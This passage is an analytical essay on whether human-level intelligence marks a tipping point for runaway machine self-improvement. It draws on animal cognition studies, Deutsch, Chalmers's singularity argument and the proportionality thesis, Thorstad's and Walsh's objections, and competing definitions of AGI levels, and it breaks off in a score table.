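A chimpanzee called Sarah provided the best evidence that an animal can reason by analogy. She reportedly judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a tin opener. In later tests with geometric figures, however, she seemed to count how many features had changed. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading, because each involved two changes. When Penn and colleagues wrote, nobody had replicated her success with the padlock and the tin.

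They make a good case that these tests don't demonstrate analogy, but their conclusion is closer to Darwin's than their title suggests. They describe the discontinuity as one in "the degree to which" humans and other animals approximate a system that manipulates symbols by rules. The gap between living species may also simply reflect extinction. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a published commentary on their article, attributes the apparent discontinuity to the loss of all our close hominid relatives. If those relatives had survived, we might see a gradual range of abilities instead of a gap. Machines can have intermediate abilities that no living animal has, so the gap between apes and people doesn't tell us that machines will jump from one level to the other.

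### Crows that match relations

In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008), the psychologist Edward Wasserman also replied to Penn and colleagues, suggesting that animals might reach more advanced relational thought if they first had the right experiences. He later worked with researchers in Moscow on an experiment of this sort, described in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues, 2015). Two hooded crows first learned to match cards by identity. A crow saw a sample card between two cups, each with a card on top, and found mealworms in the cup whose card matched the sample in colour, shape or number of items.

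The crows then saw cards with pairs of items for the first time. Each session had 48 trials, and in 36 of them one choice matched the sample physically. In the other 12, neither choice did, and only the relation within each pair could guide the crows. On these trials both cups contained food, so the crows couldn't learn the rule from their rewards.

The researchers tested size, shape and colour in turn. Across the first sessions of the three tests, the crows chose the relational match in 56 of 72 trials (77.78%), where guessing would give 50%. They did about as well on the identity trials (72.69%), and their accuracy didn't change significantly over the eight sessions of each test.

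Relational matching without specific training is therefore not unique to primates. It is less clear whether the crows were reasoning by analogy, because they too could have matched the amount of variety in each pair. Smirnova and colleagues warn that crows may not process the relations as people do. *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* accepts the objection about variety and notes that researchers who study vertebrates have used spatial-position tasks to avoid it. Martin-Ordas (2025), in *Relational similarity in wild bumblebees*, writes that researchers usually believe analogical reasoning to be rather unique to people.

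Another experiment tested recursion, the embedding of a structure inside another of the same kind, as when one clause sits in the middle of another. Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, trained two carrion crows to peck brackets on a screen in the orders { } and { [ ] }. They then showed the birds round and square brackets together for the first time, and rewarded any order. Only 2 of the 24 possible orders nest one pair inside the other, so random pecking would produce a nested order 8% of the time. The crows produced one in 80 of 212 trials, or 38%. This was about as often as children in an earlier study, and more often than macaques on their first attempt.

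If the crows had learned only that opening brackets come first, they should have produced crossed orders such as ( [ ) ] as often as nested ones, but they did so in only 38 trials. With three pairs of brackets, 43% of their responses were fully nested. Penn and colleagues could still reply that the two halves of a pair look alike, so the crows were using a relation they could see. Each such experiment makes it harder to name a single ability that all humans have and no other animal does, though none shows that crows are any closer to being able to design a computer.

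### Universal explainers

Deutsch draws the line at the ability to create explanations, which people do by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He thinks apes learn useful behaviours from each other without understanding what the behaviours are for. Since humans can create explanations and apes can't, he argues in the Oxford Martin School essay, the information for this ability must lie in the relatively tiny number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A small genetic change would therefore have had an enormous effect.

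For Deutsch (2019), however, the special status of human level counts against superintelligence. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he says that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. Human brains can therefore think anything an artificial mind can, apart from limits of speed and memory, and people can use technology to make up for both. On this view, the step from ape to human was the last qualitative one, so machines could never be as far above people as people are above insects.

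The limits of speed and memory are larger than this suggests. A person who performs one operation a second needs about 32 years to do a billion, which a phone can do in a second. One participant in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, argues that finite memory restricts which theories a person can entertain, so that "quantitative limitations amount to qualitative limitations". A person can also work through a program by hand, one instruction at a time, without understanding what it does.

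The tipping-point claim is also about pace, so a difference in speed alone could matter a lot. Walsh replies that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a point-by-point answer to Walsh, Yampolskiy (2017) thinks that such a dog might play "a decent game" with thousands of years of training. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers have spent decades teaching symbols to apes and other animals. According to Penn and colleagues, none of them has clearly mastered grammar.

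If Walsh is right about the dog, his argument gives a reason to expect a threshold. Making a dog think a thousand times faster would achieve very little, but doing the same for a competent engineer would achieve a lot, because the engineer can already do design work. The benefit of faster hardware could then rise sharply once machines have the abilities that design requires, whether or not those abilities differ in kind from a dog's.

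### Culture as the source of the difference

Perhaps individual human brains are not so remarkable, and people do more than apes because they learn from each other. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave a large set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees had very similar skills with physical problems, and the children were ahead only with social ones. If people just had more general intelligence, the children should have done better at everything. The children were too young to have gone to school or learned to read, though larger differences in physical reasoning may appear later in childhood.

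Social skills matter because they allow cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it learned from the last. Nobody working alone could figure out how to split the atom in one lifetime. Tomasello and Rakoczy, whom Penn and colleagues quote, say that the cognitive skills of a child who grew up alone on a desert island would not differ "very much" from those of other apes.

Penn and colleagues reject this. Some deaf children who have no language around them invent sign languages with a grammar. One man had lost his grammar and most of his vocabulary, but he still managed his family's finances and passed tests of reasoning about causes and other people's thoughts. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, accepts the gap but asks whether external systems of symbols produce it. The man had learned a language before he lost it, so it could have changed his brain. Penn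 and colleagues concede that this is possible, but ask why language has this effect only on human brains. Their question is a good one, because the animals who learned symbols had years of human company and didn't become human thinkers, so culture seems to need a brain that can make use of it.

Other animals have some of the abilities needed to accumulate knowledge across generations. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes Boesch's argument that chimpanzees developed techniques such as nut-cracking and honey extraction in stages. He inferred these stages from differences between groups rather than observing them.

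Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, tested a stricter requirement, that an animal can learn from others something it couldn't have discovered alone. They built a box containing sugar solution, which a bee could reach only by pushing a blue tab out of the way, with no reward for that step, and then pushing a red one. Three colonies had access to these boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened one. The experimenters could train bees to open the box only by putting a temporary reward under the blue tab. Five of 15 untrained bees then learned to open it while foraging beside trained ones for up to 13.3 hours in total.

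The bees show that this sort of learning isn't unique to people. But the experimenters devised the technique, and the bees didn't go on to build a series of improvements. Human culture seems to differ in how long such a series can become.

A toy model shows how a series like this might suddenly take off. Suppose each generation keeps a share *f* of what the previous one knew and adds new knowledge equal to a share *b* of it. Total knowledge is then multiplied by *f* + *b* each generation.

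| Share kept (*f*) | Share added (*b*) | Growth factor | Knowledge after 100 generations (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 1.03 | 19 |

The people in the two rows are equally inventive. The only difference is that the second group forgets less, so its knowledge grows without limit while the first group's dwindles. A group can cross the model's tipping point, *f* + *b* = 1, without anyone in it becoming more intelligent.

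Deutsch says that our ancestors could think creatively for hundreds of thousands of years while almost nothing changed. In his account, they used this ability to copy their elders, and their cultures suppressed anything new, which in the model means a high *f* and a *b* close to zero. His description of this suppression is largely conjecture. Small populations may also have held back progress, although Deutsch thinks population has never been the biggest factor, citing ancient Athens. Whatever the cause, the stasis is evidence that brains with human abilities are not enough for a runaway. When progress did speed up, people's institutions and records had changed far more than their brains.

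If culture accounts for most of the difference, then it matters less when a machine equals one human brain. Language models get a large part of human culture from text, without repeating the evolution that enabled people to create it. To change the pace of progress, they would have to add to that culture, and most people add very little to any technical field. Machines may also be better than people at keeping what they learn. Yampolskiy points out that people can copy intelligent software, and that machines might share complex ideas directly. A thousand copies of a system could share what one of them learned, and they wouldn't have to suppress new ideas to preserve old ones. So progress might speed up while every machine is still less able than a good engineer, or it might not speed up even after one machine is more able.

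### Is the argument from machine-building circular?

Proponents of the tipping point have a more direct reason for choosing human level. They argue that humans are the only creatures able to design new intelligence, and that the minds we design won't have to wait for evolution to improve them. Walsh says this "supposes its conclusion". It assumes that people are intelligent enough to design a machine intelligent enough to start the runaway, which the argument was supposed to establish.

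Yampolskiy answers that some experts consider human level special because of the Church–Turing thesis, not bias. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape for memory. As he words the thesis, a person with unlimited resources can compute exactly those functions of whole numbers that a Turing machine can. He concludes from this that human intelligence is equivalent to a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

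This reply doesn't address the charge of circularity, and it picks out the wrong threshold. The person in the thesis only has to follow rules accurately, with as much paper and time as the job requires, so even a very unintelligent clerk would qualify. A cheap computer would also be universal if it had unlimited memory, and so would the general-purpose computers of the 1950s, which didn't set off a runaway. Deutsch avoids this difficulty because he requires creativity as well as universality.

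Elsewhere in the same paper, Yampolskiy is much closer to Walsh. He says nobody knows the minimum intelligence a system needs to start improving itself. He thinks one can argue for human level, but he can't rule out a lower one. He says the minimum might also be higher, because human programmers have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and don't understand how it produces their intelligence.

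A better answer to Walsh is to set out the premises. The first is that people can build a machine better than they are at designing machines. The second is that any designer at least as good as that machine can build an even better designer. Chalmers treats this second step more carefully in his recursive argument. Together the premises imply a series of ever better machines. They don't imply that the series will be fast or get very far, since the improvements could shrink each time.

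The premises together imply the conclusion, but that is true of every valid argument and doesn't make this one circular. It would be circular if nobody could have a reason to believe the premises without already believing in the runaway. Walsh's own views show otherwise. He expects people to build superhuman machines, so he accepts something close to the first premise. He doubts the second, because he says such a machine may still not be adequate to start a runaway. Both premises are empirical, since people can try to build such a machine and, if they succeed, watch what it builds.

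Walsh's charge does hold against a shorter version of the argument, which infers that we are good enough simply because we are unique. The fastest runner in a school may not be fast enough for the Olympics. People are better than chimpanzees at building computers, but it doesn't follow that people can build a machine that is better than they are at designing such machines.

### Does learning from people set a ceiling?

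Human level could also be special in the opposite way, as the level where progress slows. Language models learn mostly from what people have written. A model that knows less than those people can improve by imitating them more closely, but once it has caught up, it has nothing better to imitate.

Imitation alone can take a model somewhat further than this suggests. If three specialists each answer 70% of questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent, most of them will be right 78% of the time. A model that learned their most common answer would therefore do better than any of the three. It could also combine knowledge from fields that no one person has studied. But it would still repeat mistakes that nearly everyone makes, and it couldn't copy an answer that nobody has written down.

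Walsh observed in 2016 that machine learning systems often stop improving at a task, whatever adjustments people make. He was describing a limit of the algorithms, and didn't connect it with human level. The argument about imitation links this plateau to human level, but only for systems with no other source of feedback.

Games can provide such a source. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. After three days, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier. The rules determine who has won, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. AlphaGo Zero had no human games to imitate, so there was no reason for it to slow down at the level of human players. Games can have ceilings of their own, though. Yampolskiy mentions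 checkers, where researchers have worked out perfect play, so no further improvement is possible.

Mathematics and programming offer something similar, because a computer can check many of the answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on R1-Zero, an experimental model it made by having an ordinary language model practise extensively on such problems. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, a program marked the final answers, and the training made the more successful lines of reasoning more likely. DeepSeek supplied no worked solutions during this training. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

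So a language model can improve a great deal without copying anyone's solutions. R1-Zero doesn't show that such a model can go beyond the best people, because people set the problems and already knew the answers. The people who set the FrontierMath problems also knew the answers.

Practice with a checker also works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem in 1 of 20 attempts, 64 attempts will include at least one success 96% of the time, and training can build on that success. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, 64 attempts will almost certainly yield nothing to learn from. The model then needs easier problems that lead up to the hard one, and at the frontier of knowledge people may not know what those are.

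Other work has no answer that a program can check. Deutsch thinks this includes all creation of explanations, because people revise their goals as they go, and he concludes that training towards a testable objective can't produce general intelligence. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he gave a similar answer when Sam Altman proposed a test for AGI, saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". His argument goes too far as an objection to training on checkable answers, since a system that can't choose its own goals might still design better machines for people who can. But it does identify work that machines may still have to learn mainly by imitating people. A program can time a piece of code immediately. Testing whether a new way of training models is better may mean training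 a large model for weeks, and it may take years to learn whether a research question was worth asking. Machines could go far beyond people at writing fast code while levelling off near the best human judgement at choosing research questions.

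## Does the runaway argument need a human threshold or a single scale?

Machines with such an uneven profile might still improve themselves very fast, depending on which abilities machine design requires. Chalmers gave the most careful version of the runaway argument in 2010. He numbered the premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to choose a premise to reject. The numbering also makes it easier to see which premises involve human-level intelligence or a single scale of intelligence.

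### The three premises

1. Before long, there will be Chalmers's AI (at least average human level).
2. If there is, then soon after there will be AI+ (above the most intelligent human).
3. If there is AI+, then soon after there will be AI++ (superintelligence).

Chalmers calls these the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on research or a lack of interest. The condition doesn't make the argument trivial, because a lack of capacity isn't a defeater. If machines stopped improving because neither they nor anyone else could design a better one, the argument would be wrong.

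Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave intelligently. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers gave the second argument less weight in 2012, when he replied to 26 commentaries on his paper. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that the evolution of intelligence might have been extraordinarily lucky. We couldn't tell from our own existence, because however rarely intelligence evolves, intelligent observers will always find that it evolved on their own planet.

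The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children, the standard way to create human-level intelligence, isn't obviously extendible, because better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain simulation isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers thinks programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible.

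His preferred argument for the first premise therefore relies on a method that doesn't support the second. He answers that simulated researchers on fast hardware could help find a method that can be extended. The problem matters less now, because today's leading systems come from machine learning, and companies have repeatedly extended that method with larger models, more data and more practice on problems with checkable answers.

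Someone could reject the extension premise by claiming that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that our ability to create intelligence stops exactly at our own level. Both claims treat the human level as special, so the suspicion of human self-regard that motivates the anthropocentrism objection counts against them too.

### The creator's level as the threshold

Chalmers argues for the amplification premise by induction. He calls the first AI+ system AI<sub>1</sub> and its creator, human or machine, AI<sub>0</sub>. He defines δ as the difference in intelligence between them, and counts one system as "significantly" more intelligent than another if it leads by at least δ.

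The key assumption is that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could. Chalmers's addition to Good's argument then implies that the system can create something significantly more intelligent than itself, and so can each of its successors. After enough increases in intelligence of at least δ, the series reaches AI++.

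Suppose that on some scale the average adult is at 100 and the people who build AI are at 150. If the best machine they can build is at 165, δ is 15, and the series continues with machines at 180, 195 and so on. If the best machine they can build is at 120, the series doesn't start, because that machine is a worse designer than the people who made it. It has passed the average adult, but this makes no difference to the argument.

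The argument doesn't need a machine more intelligent than every human either. AI+ is defined as exceeding the most intelligent human, but the induction uses only the premise that the machine is more intelligent than its creator. If the most intelligent person alive has never worked on AI, a machine could start the series without surpassing her.

Chalmers also allows that the series could start far below human level, with a system that was less intelligent than people overall but could design better systems, and then pass human level. He mentions evolution as an indirect example, since less intelligent animals gave rise to more intelligent ones through reproduction, variation and natural selection. Another example is the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. But evolution took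 hundreds of millions of years, and in 2012 Chalmers wrote that attempts to implement Gödel machines lagged far behind the theory. He thinks people are the clearest case of a system that can amplify intelligence.

An article on Scroll.in argues that a tipping point below human level is unlikely, because people could probably simulate a machine at that level today and use it to build a smarter one. This assumes that we can build anything less intelligent than ourselves, but nobody can yet simulate a dog's brain. The article also raises the possibility that the tipping point is far above human level and that we aren't smart enough to build a machine that reaches it.

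Chalmers's argument depends on a "takeoff point", the level of intelligence at which a system can create something more intelligent than itself. If people have not reached this point, we can't start the series of increasingly intelligent systems. If we have, machines that surpass us only take over the design work, and are not the first to reach it.

This leaves the change of pace unexplained. The induction guarantees that each step is at least as large as the step from AI<sub>0</sub> to AI<sub>1</sub>, which people took, but not how soon it will come. Chalmers argues that later steps will come faster by separately assuming that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain. Without this assumption or some reason to expect larger steps, his argument could be sound even if the tipping-point claim were false.

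### The proportionality thesis in numbers

Chalmers's key assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its creator, the best machine it can design should be at least 10% more intelligent than the best its creator could design.

The table compares four patterns of improvement that each begin with a 10% gain. Intelligence starts at 1, and the target is 100, Chalmers's example of a multiple that might count as superintelligence.

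| Gains in successive generations | Level after 10 generations | Generations needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 11%, 12.1%, ... (each gain a tenth larger than the last) | 4.4 | 20 |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, ... | 2.6 | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, ... (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33 | about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, ... (each gain half the last) | 1.21 | never |

The fourth pattern is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis could fail. Every machine designs a better one, but the level never rises above about 1.21. Walsh makes the same point: a system whose improvements keep halving could at most double its intelligence. His figure assumes that the first improvement adds half the original amount, and a smaller first improvement would lower the ceiling.

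Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that growth with diminishing returns can continue without reaching a limit. The harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, though each term is smaller than the one before. In the third pattern in the table, the gains also keep shrinking and the level has no upper limit, but the level takes about 620 generations to double. So Yampolskiy is right about the mathematics, but growth without limit can still be far too slow to count as an explosion.

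The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of exponentially smaller increases in intelligence approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series because they require each increase to be at least δ. This answers the formal objection but leaves open whether real machines would produce such increases. Chalmers acknowledged that the proportionality thesis was the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

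Chalmers says the thesis need only hold for machines of a certain type and for a limited number of generations, such as 100. A hundredfold increase within 100 generations would require gains of at least 4.7% per generation. With gains of 1%, it would take 463 generations.

If each generation takes two years, 49 generations take 98 years, which is slow for an explosion. Chalmers combines the intelligence explosion with a "speed explosion", in which each generation also thinks twice as fast as the last. If every generation needs the same amount of thinking and the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total stays under four years, however many generations there are. He accepts that physical laws would eventually stop this process, but doubts that human thinking is near the limit.

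### Thorstad on sustained growth

Chalmers supports the thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He describes the difference in their design capacities as relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed "nothing of importance". He infers that a 10% increase in the relevant abilities may well lead to an increase of much more than 10% in the next generation.

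The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives two reasons why this example doesn't support the thesis. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high through many generations. Second, intelligence isn't the same as the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. We could compare design abilities instead, but then it isn't clear that the difference between Turing and an average person was small, or that his machines had any design ability.

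These criticisms are convincing and leave the thesis with very little direct support. Thorstad also gives reasons to think it is false. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may come close to the human level, and focuses on the growth that would have to follow. Because the claim is extraordinary, he thinks it needs extraordinary evidence.

One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell by a factor of 18, so companies had to put far more people and money into the work. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where even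 a better angler will find that the easy fish are gone.

Falling research productivity doesn't rule out runaway growth, because more intelligent machines would also get more research done in a year. Suppose that each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last and does 10% more design work in a year, and that the first generation takes two years to design. If each new generation takes 5% more work than the previous one, the machines produce each generation faster than the last and reach a hundredfold increase in intelligence in about 40 years. If it takes 20% more work, each generation takes longer, and the same increase takes about 1,500 years. Research productivity falls in both cases. The historical figures that Thorstad cites show that the work gets harder, but not whether machines would improve fast enough to compensate.

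Bottlenecks are another of his reasons. If nine-tenths of a ten-hour process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't go any faster, the process still takes an hour. A machine might design a new chip in seconds, but somebody would still have to mine the materials and build the factory. Physical limits also stop growth. For example, heat and quantum effects interfere when transistors become too small. These points are sound, but a tenfold increase in the pace of research would still be a dramatic change.

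Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. But the chess result depends on the choice of scale. Chess strength is usually measured in Elo points, and each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in those odds.

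Even fast growth may not last. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

His objections are strongest against sustained growth over many orders of magnitude, which is what he set out to refute. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. If machines improved tenfold in a few years after surpassing their designers and then levelled off, he would be right that there was no singularity, but the tipping-point claim would still be true.

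Chalmers had suggested another way machines could have a large effect despite diminishing returns. Suppose that machines never become much better thinkers than the best people, but that one system can do in a second what hundreds of scientists did in five years on the Manhattan Project. He thinks such a system would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. By his own definition, extra speed alone isn't extra intelligence, so this wouldn't strictly be an intelligence explosion, though the distinction would hardly matter to anyone competing with the system.

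### Being intelligent and creating intelligence

Walsh considers the "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest against a singularity. He distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to get better at doing it. A machine might learn to understand texts or prove mathematical identities without being able to improve the algorithm with which it learned. In 2016, deep learning had greatly improved speech and image recognition, but this had not improved deep learning itself, which people still had to do. People, too, find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning in general.

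Walsh directs this distinction at Chalmers's claim that if machine learning produces AI, it is likely that "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm" soon after. But "we" refers to human researchers, and the claim is part of the extension premise, which doesn't require machines to improve anything. Walsh also doubts that people will find the improvement easy. That objection is relevant, but researchers have made a great deal of progress since he wrote. His distinction is more damaging to the amplification premise, which requires machines to do the designing.

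Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligent system is by definition better than people in every domain, including AI research, so the distinction disappears for such a system. But this answer doesn't cover a machine that is better than people at most things and worse at AI research. It also doesn't show that further improvement is possible. That remains speculative, which is why Yampolskiy thinks Walsh's objection is probably the strongest of the six.

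The science fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a related argument in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, an essay in *The New Yorker*. Locus' *Blinks* (2021) quotes the subtitle's claim that the singularity "will probably never come". Chiang observes that many people have an IQ of 130 and some have an IQ of 160, but none of them has raised another person's IQ from 70 to 100. The argument for an intelligence explosion implies that this should be easier than creating something more intelligent than oneself. Nobody has made animals more intelligent either.

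This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't automatically bring the ability to create more of it. However, Chiang's examples all involve changing an existing brain, which may be harder than building a new machine. Engineers can build an aircraft that flies faster than sound, for example, even though nobody can make a pigeon do so. Brains are also hard to modify because we can't copy, edit and test them as programmers can with software.

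Chalmers discusses a similar case in his 2012 reply. A teacher at one of his talks suggested that Good's argument should also apply to teaching. If we trained a "superteacher", better at every kind of teaching than any existing teacher, that person could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubts that we could train the first superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10% better can make pupils 10% better at teaching, because brain capacity may limit what they can learn. The example has the same form as the argument about machines, but hardly anyone would accept the conclusion. Whether such a series leads to an explosion therefore depends on what the designers can change.

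### The argument without a general scale

Walsh and Thorstad both object that intelligence differs from the ability to create intelligence. The runaway argument can avoid this objection by starting with that ability. Chalmers does this in a version he wrote for people who doubt that intelligence is a single property, and that version doesn't use the concept of intelligence at all.

Chalmers replaces intelligence with two capacities, *G* and *H*. *G* is self-amplifying: an increase in *G* brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to create systems with *G*. *H* is a capacity we care about that rises with *G*. For example, *G* might be programming ability and *H* some particular reasoning ability. Chalmers argues that if people can create systems with more *G* than they have, then *G* will explode, and *H* with it, unless there are defeaters.

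His formal version assigns every system *x* a positive number *G*(*x*) for its level of the capacity. A second number, *G*′(*x*), is the highest level of *G* in any system that *x* could create. *G* is self-amplifying relative to people if it meets two conditions:

- *G*′(us) > *G*(us), so people can create a system with more *G* than they have.
- For any two systems *a* and *b* in the series that follows, if *G*(*a*) > *G*(*b*), then *G*′(*a*)/*G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*).

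Chalmers calls the relation in the second condition "strict tracking". It is the proportionality thesis again, restated for one capacity.

Suppose that our programming ability, *G*(us), is 100 and that the best programmer we can build has an ability, *G*′(us), of 110. The new system has 1.1 times our ability, so by the second condition the best system it can create has an ability of at least 1.1 × 110, or 121. That system can create one with an ability of at least 133.1, and so on without limit. If the best system the first machine could build had an ability of only 115.5, the second condition would fail in the first generation, because the machine would have 1.1 times our programming ability but only 1.05 times our design capacity.

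Chalmers requires only that *H* show "loose tracking" of *G*, meaning that for any level of *H*, there is some level of *G* above which every system exceeds that level of *H*. If a thousandfold increase in *G* is enough for a hundredfold increase in *H*, and each generation improves *G* by 10%, then *H* will increase a hundredfold within 73 generations.

Loose tracking is too weak to support the claim that *H* explodes along with *G*. Suppose *H* is the base-10 logarithm of *G*, so *H* is 2 when *G* is 100. *H* then has no upper limit, as loose tracking requires. But 49 generations of 10% gains, which raise *G* more than a hundredfold, only double *H*. A hundredfold increase in *H* takes 4,784 generations. And if *H* has a ceiling, as skill at checkers does once a program plays perfectly, even loose tracking fails. The formal argument therefore shows that *H* will eventually become as high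 as we like, but not that this will happen soon. The tipping-point claim would need a closer connection between *G* and *H*.

This version doesn't require anyone to rank an octopus against a parrot, or a chatbot against an accountant. *G* could explode even if Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no set of weights combines them properly. The only human level this version needs is the designers' level of *G*, not that of an average person or the most intelligent human.

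The argument still needs a scale for *G*, and because it compares ratios of *G*, the problem of rescaling returns. Programming is also a mixture of skills, such as writing correct code quickly and knowing what to write. The measure has to combine them so that it predicts how good a system the programmer can build. Experiments can at least test whether it does, but they can't settle how much weight a measure of general intelligence should give to musical ability.

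The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who commented on Chalmers's paper, objected that any measure of intelligence devised by people would be so anthropocentric that it would distort what it measured. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would matter to us. This is a good defence of a human-centred choice of *H*, because the purpose of *H* is to pick out what we care about. It doesn't work for *G*, because caring about an ability doesn't make it self-amplifying.

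### Whether *G* and *H* stay correlated in machines

Chalmers lists three kinds of obstacle to an explosion. *G* might not amplify itself, *G* might not correlate with anything interesting, or something might stop people or machines from using their capacities. He considers the last kind the most serious, and thinks the most likely obstacles are motivational, such as a decision not to build better machines. The second kind replaces the objection to a single scale. We no longer have to assume that all abilities form one quantity, but we have to show that the abilities we care about rise when *G* does.

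Chalmers points out that the correlations among people's abilities may not carry over to machines. Scores on AI benchmarks correlate strongly, but those scores come from models that people designed. The argument requires the correlation to continue "downstream", in machines that other machines design and that may be far more capable than any in the data. If each generation chose its successor only for programming ability, it would not be selecting for skill in diplomacy or medical judgement. Those skills might improve anyway, if they draw on the same reasoning as programming, or they might not improve at all.

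Chalmers weakens the requirement in two ways. The correlation need only hold for one type of system that people or machines could build, such as those with a particular architecture. *G* also need not correlate with *H* itself, only with the ability to create systems that have *H*. In his example, better designers are not especially likely to be happier, but they may be better at creating happy systems if they choose to. Similarly, a machine that was a superb programmer but a poor doctor might be able to build a good medical system.

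To do that, it would need a way to tell good medical judgement from bad, and the results of a treatment may take years to appear. An explosion in programming ability might do little to shorten that wait, so *G* could rise very quickly while some of the abilities people care about improved slowly.

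## Which human does the machine have to surpass?

The runaway argument depends on how machines compare with the people who design AI systems. Most definitions of human-level AI compare machines with other people, and they disagree about which people. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "illusion of consensus" because people use the same term, AGI, and assume that they also share a goal.

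### Whom the definitions choose

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed "Levels of AGI", most of which are defined by percentiles of skilled adults. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one at the 90th and an "Exceptional" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. To be rated at a given level, a general system has to reach it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI and thought that no public system was yet Competent AGI.

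The scale is harder than it looks because it compares machines only with "skilled" adults. Suppose one adult in a thousand can read Finnish. A machine that translates Finnish worse than nine-tenths of those readers is still ahead of 99.9% of all adults, but it is only at the 10th percentile on this scale. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead recommends comparing machines with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and the same machine would look close to superhuman against that group.

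Morris and colleagues also placed other people's definitions on their ladder. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that the best language models were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. On the ladder, that is Emerging AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which is based on economically valuable work, comes closest to Exceptional AGI. So two people can disagree about whether AGI has arrived because one is comparing machines with an unskilled person and the other with the top 1% of skilled people.

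Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, chose a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence that grew partly out of Carroll's hierarchy, and gave each ability 10% of the total. These are their scores for two OpenAI models:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
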